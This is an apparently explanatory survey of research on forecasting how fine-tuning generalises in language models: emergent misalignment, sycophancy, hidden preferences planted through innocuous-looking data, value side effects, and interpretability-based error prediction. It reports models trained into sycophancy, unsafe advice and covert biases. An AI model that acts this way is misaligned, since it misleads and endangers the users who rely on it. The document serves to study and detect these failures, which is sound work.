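The language models that only read the examples did worse than a forecast that ignored the dataset. The combined forecaster also relies on language models to read the data, but it leaves the final probability to a formula. One language model samples 100 to 200 of the examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another uses the report to score how coherently the data push a model towards each failure mode. The formula is:

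s = −1.97 + 0.96·A − 0.50·C + 2.40·B − 0.19·R

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs. C is the failure mode's coherence score, and B is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. R is how often the model already gives the bad answers. All four are measured in standard deviations from their averages. If all four are at their averages, the probability is about 12 percent. If C and B are both one standard deviation above average, s is −0.07 and the probability is 48 percent.

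C has a negative weight only because it nearly duplicates B, and the forecaster does just as well without C. The large weight on B fits the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, since data that push a model strongly towards one kind of bad behaviour tend to cause several kinds.

The forecaster's probabilities were also fairly accurate. Chen and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0 and a lower score is better. Their forecaster scored 0.134, while a constant forecast of 22 percent would have scored about 0.173. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, received the same four numbers without the formula, it ranked the cases almost as well but scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

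Some of the 0.80 comes from knowing that certain failure modes emerge more often than others. This knowledge does not help a developer worried about sycophancy choose between two datasets. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within a single failure mode, predictions based on the mode's usual rate of emergence scored exactly 0.5. Adding the model's earlier rate of bad answers raised this to 0.70, and reading the data raised it to 0.80. But reading the data did not help predict which failure modes a given dataset would cause.

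The forecaster is also of little use for predicting differences between models, because three of its four numbers are the same for every model. In the training runs, differences between datasets accounted for about 33 percent of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models for 19 percent. Another 40 percent depended on the combination of model and dataset or was noise, neither of which a score for the dataset alone can capture.

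The team then used the forecasts to clean a set of 1,000 ordinary conversations, removing 244. In GPT-4.1, this reduced the increase in bad answers from 1.28 to 1.17 percentage points, while removing 244 at random reduced it to 0.73. On two other models, forecast-based removal worked better than random removal. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the cleaned data had no clear advantage over the original data.

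All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and each dataset had 1,000 examples. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o involved changes to the reward, so the benchmark does not show whether this kind of forecaster would have predicted the sycophancy. Answers to multiple-choice questions are also only a rough substitute for what a model does in conversation.

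### Data that look harmless

In subliminal learning, the training data are just numbers, so a reader can find nothing in them. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the effects of such data from activations. They built datasets to make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had people and language models filter out any example with a visible connection to the target. A keyword search and GPT-4o both failed to detect any risk in the remaining examples.

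Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the training examples before any fine-tuning, and record its activations at the last token of each example, in every layer.
2. Average the activations over the n examples: m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.
3. Ask the same model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activations while it answers: a′ = a + α · m.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour, and use this rate as the forecast.

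The number α sets how much of the average is added. If an activation is 1.0 on a test question and averages 0.3 over the training data, an α of 2 changes it to 1.6. The model's weights do not change. The method assumes that the average contains weak traces of the unintended behaviour, and that adding it to the activations amplifies them.

The method forecast that a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 would name pandas 23.2 percent of the time after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model named them 63.4 percent of the time, so the method correctly predicted an increase but greatly underestimated its size. The smaller Qwen3-14B gave mixed results.

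| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but suggested only a mild preference, whereas the trained model named Reagan nearly every time. The forecast for New York City had the wrong direction, as the model named the city less often after training. Fine-tuning on neutral data also lowered the rate, to 0.8 percent, so most of the fall had little to do with the hidden bias. Adding an average to the activations does not reproduce such general effects of training.

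The forecast also depends on the strength. With 128 examples of the Reagan data, strengths of 1, 2 and 3 gave forecasts of 18.2, 20.0 and 11.6 percent. If the strength is too high, the model starts to produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues reported the best result from among strengths between 0 and 8. A developer with a new dataset would need a rule for choosing the strength before seeing the outcome.

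Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to hostile prompts. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 40.75 percent. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety raised it to 44.85 percent, compared with a forecast of 52.1 percent. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions that did discuss safety raised it to 41.85 percent, compared with a forecast of 47.25 percent. With the instructions that discussed safety, subtracting the average at a strength of 2 raised the rate to 48 percent, slightly more than adding it did. If the average simply pointed towards unsafe behaviour, subtracting it should have lowered the rate.

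The main practical advantage of forecasting over fine-tuning is speed. For the panda data, a forecast took 449 seconds of computing on Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. On a model from Google's Gemma 3 family, it took 708 seconds, compared with 7,371. Four training examples were enough to forecast an increase for Reagan, but every example in that dataset came from the biased collection, and a mixture of biased and ordinary examples would probably be harder.

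### Side effects on other values and questions

Developers also train models to be honest, cautious or kind, and training one of these traits can change the others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast these side effects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. They trained separate copies of four open models on each of 49 of them, using either example answers or pairs of better and worse answers.

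Afterwards they tested each copy on dilemmas in which two values conflict. If a is a model's average score for a value before training and a′ is its score afterwards, the effect is:

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises

G = (a′ − a) / a if the score falls

If training for honesty raises a model's score for caution from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.5, because the training closes half of the remaining gap to 1. If the score instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5.

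To forecast G before training a model on any of the values, the team had the model write answers that supported each value and answers that opposed it. In one method, the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers gives a direction for the value. If the directions for honesty and caution are similar, training for one should also strengthen the other.

The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but training effects are not. For example, honesty training may affect caution more than caution training affects honesty. Comparing the text of the supporting and opposing answers did much better than comparing descriptions but not as well as using activations,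 so part of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour instead of definitions.

A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it may be enough to decide which side effects to test first. Liu and colleagues also trained one model on 64 different sets of six values. After the researchers inserted an answer that violated these values into the conversation, the model tended to keep to them better when the directions within the set were more alike (a correlation of 0.43). When similarity was based on descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

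Zhang and colleagues made more detailed forecasts, using activations recorded before harmful fine-tuning to predict which questions a misaligned model would answer badly. For each question, they measured the strength of the activations along 150 random directions. They fitted a formula that used these measurements to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, and tested it on questions they had left out of the fitting. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always predicting the average score.

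This formula needs scores from the fine-tuned model on some questions before it can predict the rest. It could reduce testing after training, but developers cannot use it to foresee problems before training. Zhang and colleagues tested it on only two closely related models.

They also measured how much, before fine-tuning, the activations for each test question overlapped with those for the training questions. In a middle layer, the activations for test questions with more overlap later moved in directions more similar to those taken by the training questions' activations. The relationship was much weaker in the last layer. This relationship concerns movement inside the model, and a large movement does not necessarily make an answer harmful.

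### From one subject to another

When a model has learned to give dangerous medical advice, one way to forecast how often it will give dangerous advice about home repairs is to use only measured rates of behaviour. This method comes from research on image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar images with their accuracy on images from other sources. For many pairs of sources, models of very different designs fell close to a single straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other, although accuracy was usually lower on the unfamiliar images.

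The line appears most clearly after a conversion called the **probit**. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The probit, Φ⁻¹, turns that share back into z, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Because probits aren't limited to a range like 0 to 100 percent, a straight line can continue in both directions.

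Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, applied this to the behaviour of language models:

Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Take an invented line with an intercept a of −0.5 and a slope b of 0.6.

| Rate in medicine | Its probit | −0.5 + 0.6 × probit | Forecast for home repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −0.99 | −1.10 | 14% |
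| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 84% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 54% |

The team fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Some learned to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, and others to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. The researchers varied the step size and other training settings, so the models learned the behaviour to very different degrees. The researchers then measured how often the behaviour appeared in other subjects, such as cooking and cybersecurity.

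They judged the lines by R², which compares a forecast's squared errors with those of someone who always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the average. In the main comparison of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. That is remarkable for models from four different families, but each line was scored on the same results it was fitted to.

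A stricter test fitted the line to four models and used it to forecast the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophantic behaviour but only 0.67 for unsafe behaviour. In 7 of the 50 tests with unsafe behaviour, R² was negative, which means that predicting the model's own average every time would have been more accurate. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both kinds of behaviour. In the invented example, the actual rate for home repairs could easily be 21 or 41 percent instead of the forecast 31.

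A line shared across models can give a poor forecast for one of them. When OLMo-3-7B learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, its slope for medicine was 0.16, while the slopes of the other four models were between 0.39 and 0.66. A forecast based on those four would have greatly overestimated how fast OLMo-3-7B's unsafe medical advice increased.

For some pairs of subjects, there may be no useful linear relationship between a model's accuracy on one and its accuracy on the other. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect cancer in tissue samples. Among models that were right 95 percent of the time on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. This is another example of underdetermination, and the new hospital could not have predicted a model's accuracy there from its score at the familiar hospitals.

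The line can also change with the training method. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three of a model's layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. They also compared pairs of models that had similar unsafe rates, of at least 50 percent, in the training subject. Training the last layers typically led to an unsafe rate in other subjects 28 percentage points lower than training the first. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

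Common ways of restraining training changed the slope much less. They reduced unsafe behaviour elsewhere mainly by making the model learn less of it in the first place. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with different step-size schedules.

The forecast also depends on how researchers count bad answers. Mukherjee and colleagues classed 25.4 percent of a large set of answers as unsafe using their main method, but only 4.3 percent of the same answers using the criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment. The rates still followed a line under either method, but a developer could not use a line fitted to rates from one method to forecast rates from the other.

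To use the line, the developer needs earlier results from other models in both subjects, and has to train the new model and measure its behaviour in one subject. The line saves testing the new model in the second subject but, unlike the forecasts from data, doesn't save the training run.

### What activations add

Neither the probit line nor Chen and colleagues' forecaster uses the model's internals, so both work with commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. Methods that need activations therefore have to offer something beyond what these two provide.

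The case for using activations is strongest when a reader can find nothing wrong with the data. Wang and colleagues' method gave the right direction for three of the four hidden preferences in Qwen3-14B, when neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything. Activations may also help with the large part of the variation that depends on the combination of model and dataset. A reader gives a dataset the same score whatever the model, but activations differ between models, and this difference matters in subliminal learning, for example.

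Other results are less encouraging. The trait directions that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried did not predict which way of teaching a false fact would cause more misalignment. Mukherjee and colleagues added a direction for unsafe behaviour to one model's activations and got the most unsafe answers when they added it in the middle layers. But in the same model, the slope after fine-tuning fell almost steadily from the first layers to the last. The layers where this direction had the strongest effect therefore did not predict where training would make unsafe behaviour spread furthest.

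These studies used different models, data and measures, so their scores do not show which approach forecasts best. Chen and colleagues could not run Wang and colleagues' method on the commercial models in their test. As the closest substitute, they used the rate of bad answers before training, which alone had an AUC-ROC of 0.41. This rate is measured without activations, so its score is weak evidence about methods that use them. A fair comparison would test both approaches on the same open models, with some datasets that look suspicious and some that do not.

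### Behaviour that nobody has named

All of these forecasts are for behaviour that somebody has already named. Wang and colleagues asked about favourite animals because they had built a dataset to promote pandas. AlignmentForecastBench covers 16 failure modes, and Liu and colleagues' study covers 66 values. With emergent misalignment, the first difficulty was knowing which behaviour to ask about. Someone could have correctly forecast that training on insecure code would make a model write more insecure code without learning that the model would also praise dictators.

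A longer list of behaviours helps, because asking a forecaster another question takes much less compute than training another model. Chen and colleagues suggest a more general forecast of whether a dataset will cause any misalignment. Their score B is a possible starting point, because it correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. They propose testing this by leaving some failure modes out of the forecaster's training and checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them. A developer who received such a warning would know to test widely, but not which failures to look for.

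B is also only the highest of the scores for named failure modes, and a dataset that gave a model a sudden fondness for owls would probably not raise any of them. Adding a dataset's average activations to a model does not require a list of failure modes. A developer could ask the model hundreds of open-ended questions with and without the average added, and look for any difference in the answers. Wang and colleagues measured only behaviours they had chosen beforehand, so it is not yet known whether such a search would find an unexpected change among the harmless ones.

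## Predicting from internal patterns which rule a model will follow

Many rules can fit a model's training data, and the model learns one of them. If developers can list the likely rules, they may be able to look inside the trained model for signs of which one it follows, before they have any unfamiliar inputs to test it on.

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this on a task simple enough to train hundreds of models on. They recorded the models' internal activity on familiar inputs and used it to predict how the models would answer a different kind of input.

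### Counting and nesting

The models read a string of opening and closing brackets and answer yes or no. Under the **counting rule**, the answer is yes if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The **nesting rule** also requires every closing bracket to close an earlier opening one. Both rules depend on the depth at each position j:

d(j) = opening brackets up to j − closing brackets up to j

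The counting rule requires the depth to be zero at the end of the string. The nesting rule also requires that it never fall below zero on the way.

| String | Depth at each position | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | No | No | Yes |
| ))(( | −1, −2, −1, 0 | Yes | No | No |

Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could get all of them right with either rule. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings that satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule. A model that follows the counting rule answers yes to all of these, and a model that follows the nesting rule answers no.

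The team trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers and about 50,000 to 150,000 weights. They varied the number of attention heads, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the weight decay, a training setting that steadily reduces the weights, so that those contributing little tend to shrink toward zero. Every model answered at least 99 percent of new strings of the familiar kinds correctly.

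The models differed widely on the unfamiliar strings. Sixty-six answered yes every time, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28 answered no at least 90 percent of the time. All 28 had two or three layers, and no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

Weight decay made two-layer models favour nesting more strongly, but it pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting. Many researchers believe that weight decay favours simple rules. If they are right, which rule is simplest depends on the network.

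### A rule that appeared only on unfamiliar strings

When Li and colleagues grouped the models by their answers to the unfamiliar strings, they found a third cluster that matched neither rule. These 18 models answered yes if the string began with an opening bracket and no if it began with a closing one. All of them were one-layer models trained without weight decay.

The models did not use this first-symbol rule on familiar strings, where it would have given the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on. Many other one-layer models seemed to go through a similar phase before settling on counting, and none of those trained with weight decay kept the rule. The team saved each model at only five points during training, so they could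 not follow the change closely.

This is the most worrying result in the study for predicting failures. Testing the models on more examples of the familiar kind would not have exposed the first-symbol rule, because the models did not use it on those examples. A researcher who expected only counting or nesting would not have looked for it either.

### Heads that track depth

Li and colleagues examined the attention heads to predict which models would nest. The model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded how much each head attended from that marker to each bracket.

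A bracket is a violation if the depth there is negative, which breaks the nesting rule. A head tracks depth on a string if some threshold on its attention weights separates the violations from the other brackets. Suppose a head gives the four brackets of "))((" weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.05. The first three are violations and the last is not, so any threshold between 0.05 and 0.3 separates them. A head that gave high weights only to the brackets that are not violations would also track depth.

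A **hierarchical head** tracks depth on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. Nearly all such heads were of two types:

- A **violation-detecting head** pays more attention to the violations.
- A **sign-matching head** pays more attention to the violations if the string ends at a negative depth, and to the other brackets if it does not.

Among the models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81 percent had only the sign-matching type, 9 percent had only the violation-detecting type and 8 percent had both.

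The prediction was that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Of the two-layer and three-layer models with such a head, 96 percent answered no to most of the unfamiliar strings, as predicted. Of all the models that answered this way, 68 percent had such a head. The rest had no detectable hierarchical head, which fits earlier work showing that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

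A developer would also know how the models were built, and in one test that information alone predicted the rule better than the heads did. Li and colleagues fitted a formula to 150 of the models and tested it on the other 120. Depth, width and weight decay predicted nesting with an AUC-ROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the heads. When the team then held out all 30 models with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the heads scored 0.73 and the settings only 0.54, close to chance.

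The training settings were almost certain to score low on the second test, because the 30 models differed in only one of the three settings, their width. The test does show that the heads carry information that the settings do not, since the heads still distinguished models built in nearly the same way. That is the comparison that matters to a developer who has already chosen the design.

Descriptions of individual heads were less reliable than the prediction about the whole model. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 23 percent stopped being hierarchical on unfamiliar ones, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads became violation detectors. Even an exact description of what a head that changed did on familiar strings would have been wrong about what it did on unfamiliar ones, even if the prediction about the whole model was right.

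### Seventy-nine models that form questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test with models that turn English statements into questions. In "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the model should move "does" to the front. It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. In the training sentences these are always the same word.

The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". A model that moves the first auxiliary begins the question with "Doesn't", while a model that moves the main auxiliary begins it with "Does", which is correct.

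The 79 models each had six layers and about 19 million weights, and differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. This time the team looked for a head in the first three layers that gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80 percent of familiar sentences, and found one in 59 models.

Of the 59 models with the head, 76 percent favoured the main auxiliary on unfamiliar sentences, and they made up 85 percent of all the models that did. About 53 of the 79 models therefore favoured the main auxiliary, so guessing that every model would do so would have been right 67 percent of the time. Among the 20 models without the head, the share was about 40 percent. The head therefore helps predict which rule a model will follow, but only modestly. Its AUC-ROC was 0.76, close to the harder result for brackets.

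### Disabling the heads that predict nesting

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a model follow it less often. Li and colleagues replaced the attention in every head of the bracket models with uniform attention over the earlier tokens, then retested the models.

Across the models, those with violation-detecting heads nested less and those with sign-matching heads nested more, even though the sign-matching heads seemed to hinder nesting.

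The team got the same pattern, with smaller effects, when they overwrote one head at a time, so the result does not come only from disabling them all at once. But the reversal depends on classifying heads by their behavior on unfamiliar strings. When the team instead used behavior on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, disabling either type of head tended to reduce nesting. Some heads changed type between the two sets of strings, which may explain part of the difference.

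Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a useful part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that these heads are leftovers like the first-symbol rule, because weight decay made them more common.

On familiar strings, overwriting all the attention lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. A model's change in accuracy on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, which is far from true on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the models contain backup parts that can make up for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable on others.

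The question-forming models showed no reversal. Disabling the predictive heads changed their behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average and did not change their accuracy on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal "a proof of existence" and not a general result. But in both experiments, some heads helped to predict a behaviour that did not depend on them.

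### Does an explanation have to be true to be predictive?

These results bear on an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that a good theory describes things that exist and the causal relations among them. Instrumentalists hold that a theory only has to predict what people will observe, so a physicist can use the idea of a quark without deciding whether quarks are real.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a realist account of interpretability in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activations layer by layer. They argue that a prediction made without an explanation of the second kind is like an oracle's, which people can believe because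 the oracle has been right before, but whose reasons they cannot check.

That is a serious objection when the aim is to predict failures on unfamiliar inputs, because success on familiar ones may not carry over. It is also why the realist wants to know the causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and someone who knows that both depend on air pressure can tell that the barometer won't reliably predict storms in a pressurised cabin.

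Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They compare their method to twin studies, which have taught geneticists a great deal through correlations alone, whereas editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes and give misleading results. The same group argued in an earlier workshop paper, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues' *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024), that causal intervention is not the only basis for explaining a model's behaviour.

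Another argument for instrumentalism is that the realist's goal may be unattainable. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour can pass strict causal tests. They note that a pragmatist need not mind, as long as the explanations help people predict or control the model. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can give different predictions for unseen data. A pragmatist who wants to predict failures therefore also has to choose between competing explanations.

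*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that translates English into Spanish. To translate "the doctor", the model has to choose a masculine or a feminine form. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. Researchers could say that the neuron detects doctors or that it detects men. Both descriptions fit every familiar sentence, and the neuron causes the output under either one. But only the first description predicts a mistake when the doctor is a woman. To predict a failure, researchers therefore need the right description of what a part responds to, as well as evidence that it has a causal role.

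Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. In their view, attention patterns fail all three. That seems too harsh, at least for prediction, because in the bracket models simple measurements of attention on familiar strings predicted behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that a model follows the nesting rule with the claim that its sign-matching heads carry out that rule. The prediction depends on the first claim, which was usually true of the models with these heads. The prediction could still be right if the heads didn't carry out the rule, because they only had to be a reliable indicator that a model follows it.

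The second claim matters when someone wants to change the model. An engineer who disabled the sign-matching heads to stop a model from nesting could end up with a model that nests more. Causal knowledge may also make predictions more robust. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that features with a distinctive causal role were the most robust predictors of whether a language model's answers were correct. An explanation can predict behavior without being causally true, but people who don't know why its predictions hold have little idea when they will fail.

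### Geometric markers in image models

Doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease long before they understood how the body processes fats. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for measurements that predict neural networks' failures in the same way, without first working out the mechanism.

They measure the activations in the layer just before an image classifier's output, where all the images of cats, for example, form a cloud of points. One simple marker is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the cloud spreads out in:

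participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the cloud along one of its main directions. If the variance is 1 in each of four directions, the ratio is 16/4, or 4. If it is 3.7 in one direction and 0.1 in each of the other three, the ratio is about 1.2, so the cloud is close to a line.

Chou and colleagues focus on two related markers. **Effective dimension** also measures how many directions a cloud fills, but gives more weight to the points that matter for telling the classes apart. **Utility** runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has squeezed the images of a class together more than necessary. Squeezing can make the familiar classes easier to separate, but it may discard details needed for new ones.

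The team first trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. To test each network on unfamiliar categories, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its activations. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the familiar pictures could perform very differently on the new ones, and those with low effective dimension and low utility tended to do worse.

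Chou and colleagues then compared older and newer versions of 20 public network designs. The newer version was always more accurate on ImageNet, the large collection of photographs used to train most of the networks. They predicted that one version would do better on new categories when both of its markers were clearly higher. This rule produced predictions for 14 of the 20 pairs. They tested each prediction on nine other collections, including flowers, cars and skin lesions.

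The markers were right in 92 of the 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 percent of the time. Other geometric markers, alone or in pairs, were right between 62 and 76 percent of the time.

The gap looks less impressive beside the simpler rule of always choosing the older version, which the published accuracies show would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67 percent). Nobody would have known to adopt that rule beforehand, but its success means the markers mostly detected a single difference between the older and newer ways of training. The markers also did much worse on vision transformers (12 correct predictions out of 27) than on the other designs (80 out of 99).

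The markers are also specific to one kind of unfamiliar data. When Chou and colleagues kept the categories the same and made the pictures noisy, foggy or blocky, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. A hospital that expects blurrier X-rays would need a different marker from one that wants to reuse its network for a new disease. A low effective dimension is a warning about the network as a whole, and the hospital cannot use it to predict which images the network will misread.

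### From small models to large ones

Li and colleagues could link hierarchical heads to nesting because they had 270 models and knew how each behaved on unfamiliar strings. The developer of a leading language model usually has one finished model and cannot afford to train hundreds. The developer could study smaller models instead, but they may lack the pattern that predicts which rule the large model will follow. None of the one-layer bracket models had a hierarchical head, so a researcher who studied only those would not have learned to look for one in the deeper models.

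The method also needs a list of candidate rules. The team looked for heads that track depth because they already had the nesting rule in mind. They tried another method that didn't require having a rule in mind, fitting a formula to general statistics about attention, and it predicted nesting slightly better than the heads did. But to fit the formula, they had to know which models nested, so they still had to test models on the unfamiliar strings. Nobody can list all the rules that fit a large language model's training data, and the first-symbol rule shows that models can learn a third rule even when a task has two obvious candidates.

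Li and colleagues expect single attention heads to have less distinct roles in larger models. Karvonen and colleagues have some direct evidence that it is harder to make predictions from activations in larger models, since their tools for reading activations did not help language models predict how edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. However, their task did not involve choosing between two known rules.

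Fine-tuning may be the most practical place to try the approach on larger models. It takes little enough compute that a developer can make dozens of copies of one base model, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT, and the candidate rules are sometimes known. The work on insecure code, for example, suggests that a copy might learn either to write bad code or to be malicious in general, and a developer would want to know which. If some internal pattern on ordinary coding requests distinguished copies that had learned one rule from copies that had learned the other, the developer could check later copies for it before testing them on other kinds of request.

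## Predicting which inputs a model will get wrong

A developer who knows which rule a model follows can predict how it will treat a whole class of inputs, but a radiologist looking at one X-ray needs to know whether the model's answer for that image is wrong. The easiest evidence to get is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Confidence predicts errors fairly well on inputs similar to the training data but less well on unfamiliar ones, where people need the prediction most.

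Looking inside a model can help researchers predict its errors. If they know how the model normally solves a task, they can check whether it does the same on a new input. They may also be able to tell from its representations of two concepts that it will have trouble combining them. If they know neither of these things, they can train a detector to recognise the activations that accompanied past errors.

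### Finding the variables a model uses

Huang and colleagues chose tasks for which earlier researchers had at least partly explained how a language model finds the answer. In one task, the model has to give the name that appears only once in a passage such as "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to". According to the explanation, the model computes one intermediate variable, whether the unrepeated name came first or second, and then outputs the name in that position.

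To test this explanation, researchers have to find the variable in the activations. They use interchange interventions, in which they run the model on one input (the base) while giving a variable the value it has on another input (the source).

| | Passage | Position of the unrepeated name | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Clara and David were at work. Clara gave a book to | Second | David |
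| Source | Anna and Ben were at work. Ben gave a book to | First | Anna |

If researchers copy the position from the source into the base, the explanation predicts that the model will answer "Clara". The answer "Anna" would suggest that they had copied the name itself, and "David" would suggest that they had missed the variable.

A variable usually takes up only some of the directions in the space of activations. If P(h) is the part of the activations h that lies along those directions, the intervention is:

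h_new = h_base − P(h_base) + P(h_source)

Suppose a layer has three activations and only the first carries the variable. If the base activations are (2, 5, 1) and the source activations are (−3, 4, 7), the new activations are (−3, 5, 1).

Nobody knows the right directions beforehand. Huang and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search, which adjusts the directions step by step until copying along them produces the predicted answers as often as possible. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly. **Interchange intervention accuracy** measures the result:

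IIA = pairs in which the model gives the predicted answer / all pairs tested

If the model gives the predicted answer for 930 of 1,000 pairs, the IIA is 0.93. A high value is evidence that the model uses the variable and that the researchers have found where it is.

### Checking a new input

Once they have found the variable, researchers can use it to judge the model's answer to a new input. In **counterfactual simulation**, they do this as follows:

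1. Run the model on the new input and infer the variable's value from the answer. If the model answers "Anna", the position should be "first".
2. Copy the variable's activations from the new input into a familiar input that the model answered correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the explanation predicts, here the first name in the familiar input.
4. Repeat this with k familiar inputs and calculate the share of predicted answers.

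If nine of ten familiar passages produce the first name, the score is 0.9, and the model probably reached "Anna" in its usual way. A score of 0.4 suggests that the model reached its answer some other way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong. The tester can make this prediction without knowing the right answer.

The method assumes that a model is more likely to make a mistake when it departs from its usual way of solving a task. It could raise a false alarm if the model found the right answer by another route. It could also miss an error if the model clearly computed "second" when the correct value was "first" and answered accordingly. A tester who can work out the correct value from the input can catch that error, but often knows the right answer anyway.

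**Value probing** takes less computation than counterfactual simulation because it doesn't need repeated runs on familiar inputs, but it usually predicted errors less well. Researchers train a probe on the variable's directions to recognise its possible values, and use the probability of the most likely value as the score. If the probe gives "first" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.97. If it gives "first" 0.55 and "second" 0.45, the score is only 0.55, because the activations lie between the two values.

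### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five tasks. For each task, they made two changes that caused more errors without changing the right way to solve it.

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable they checked | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Give the name that appears only once | Position of the name | Names of Chinese poets; a reworded question |
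| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two limits | Result of comparing the price with each limit | Another currency; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Country | Another language; examples from a single country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Position of the chosen option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra, misleading option |
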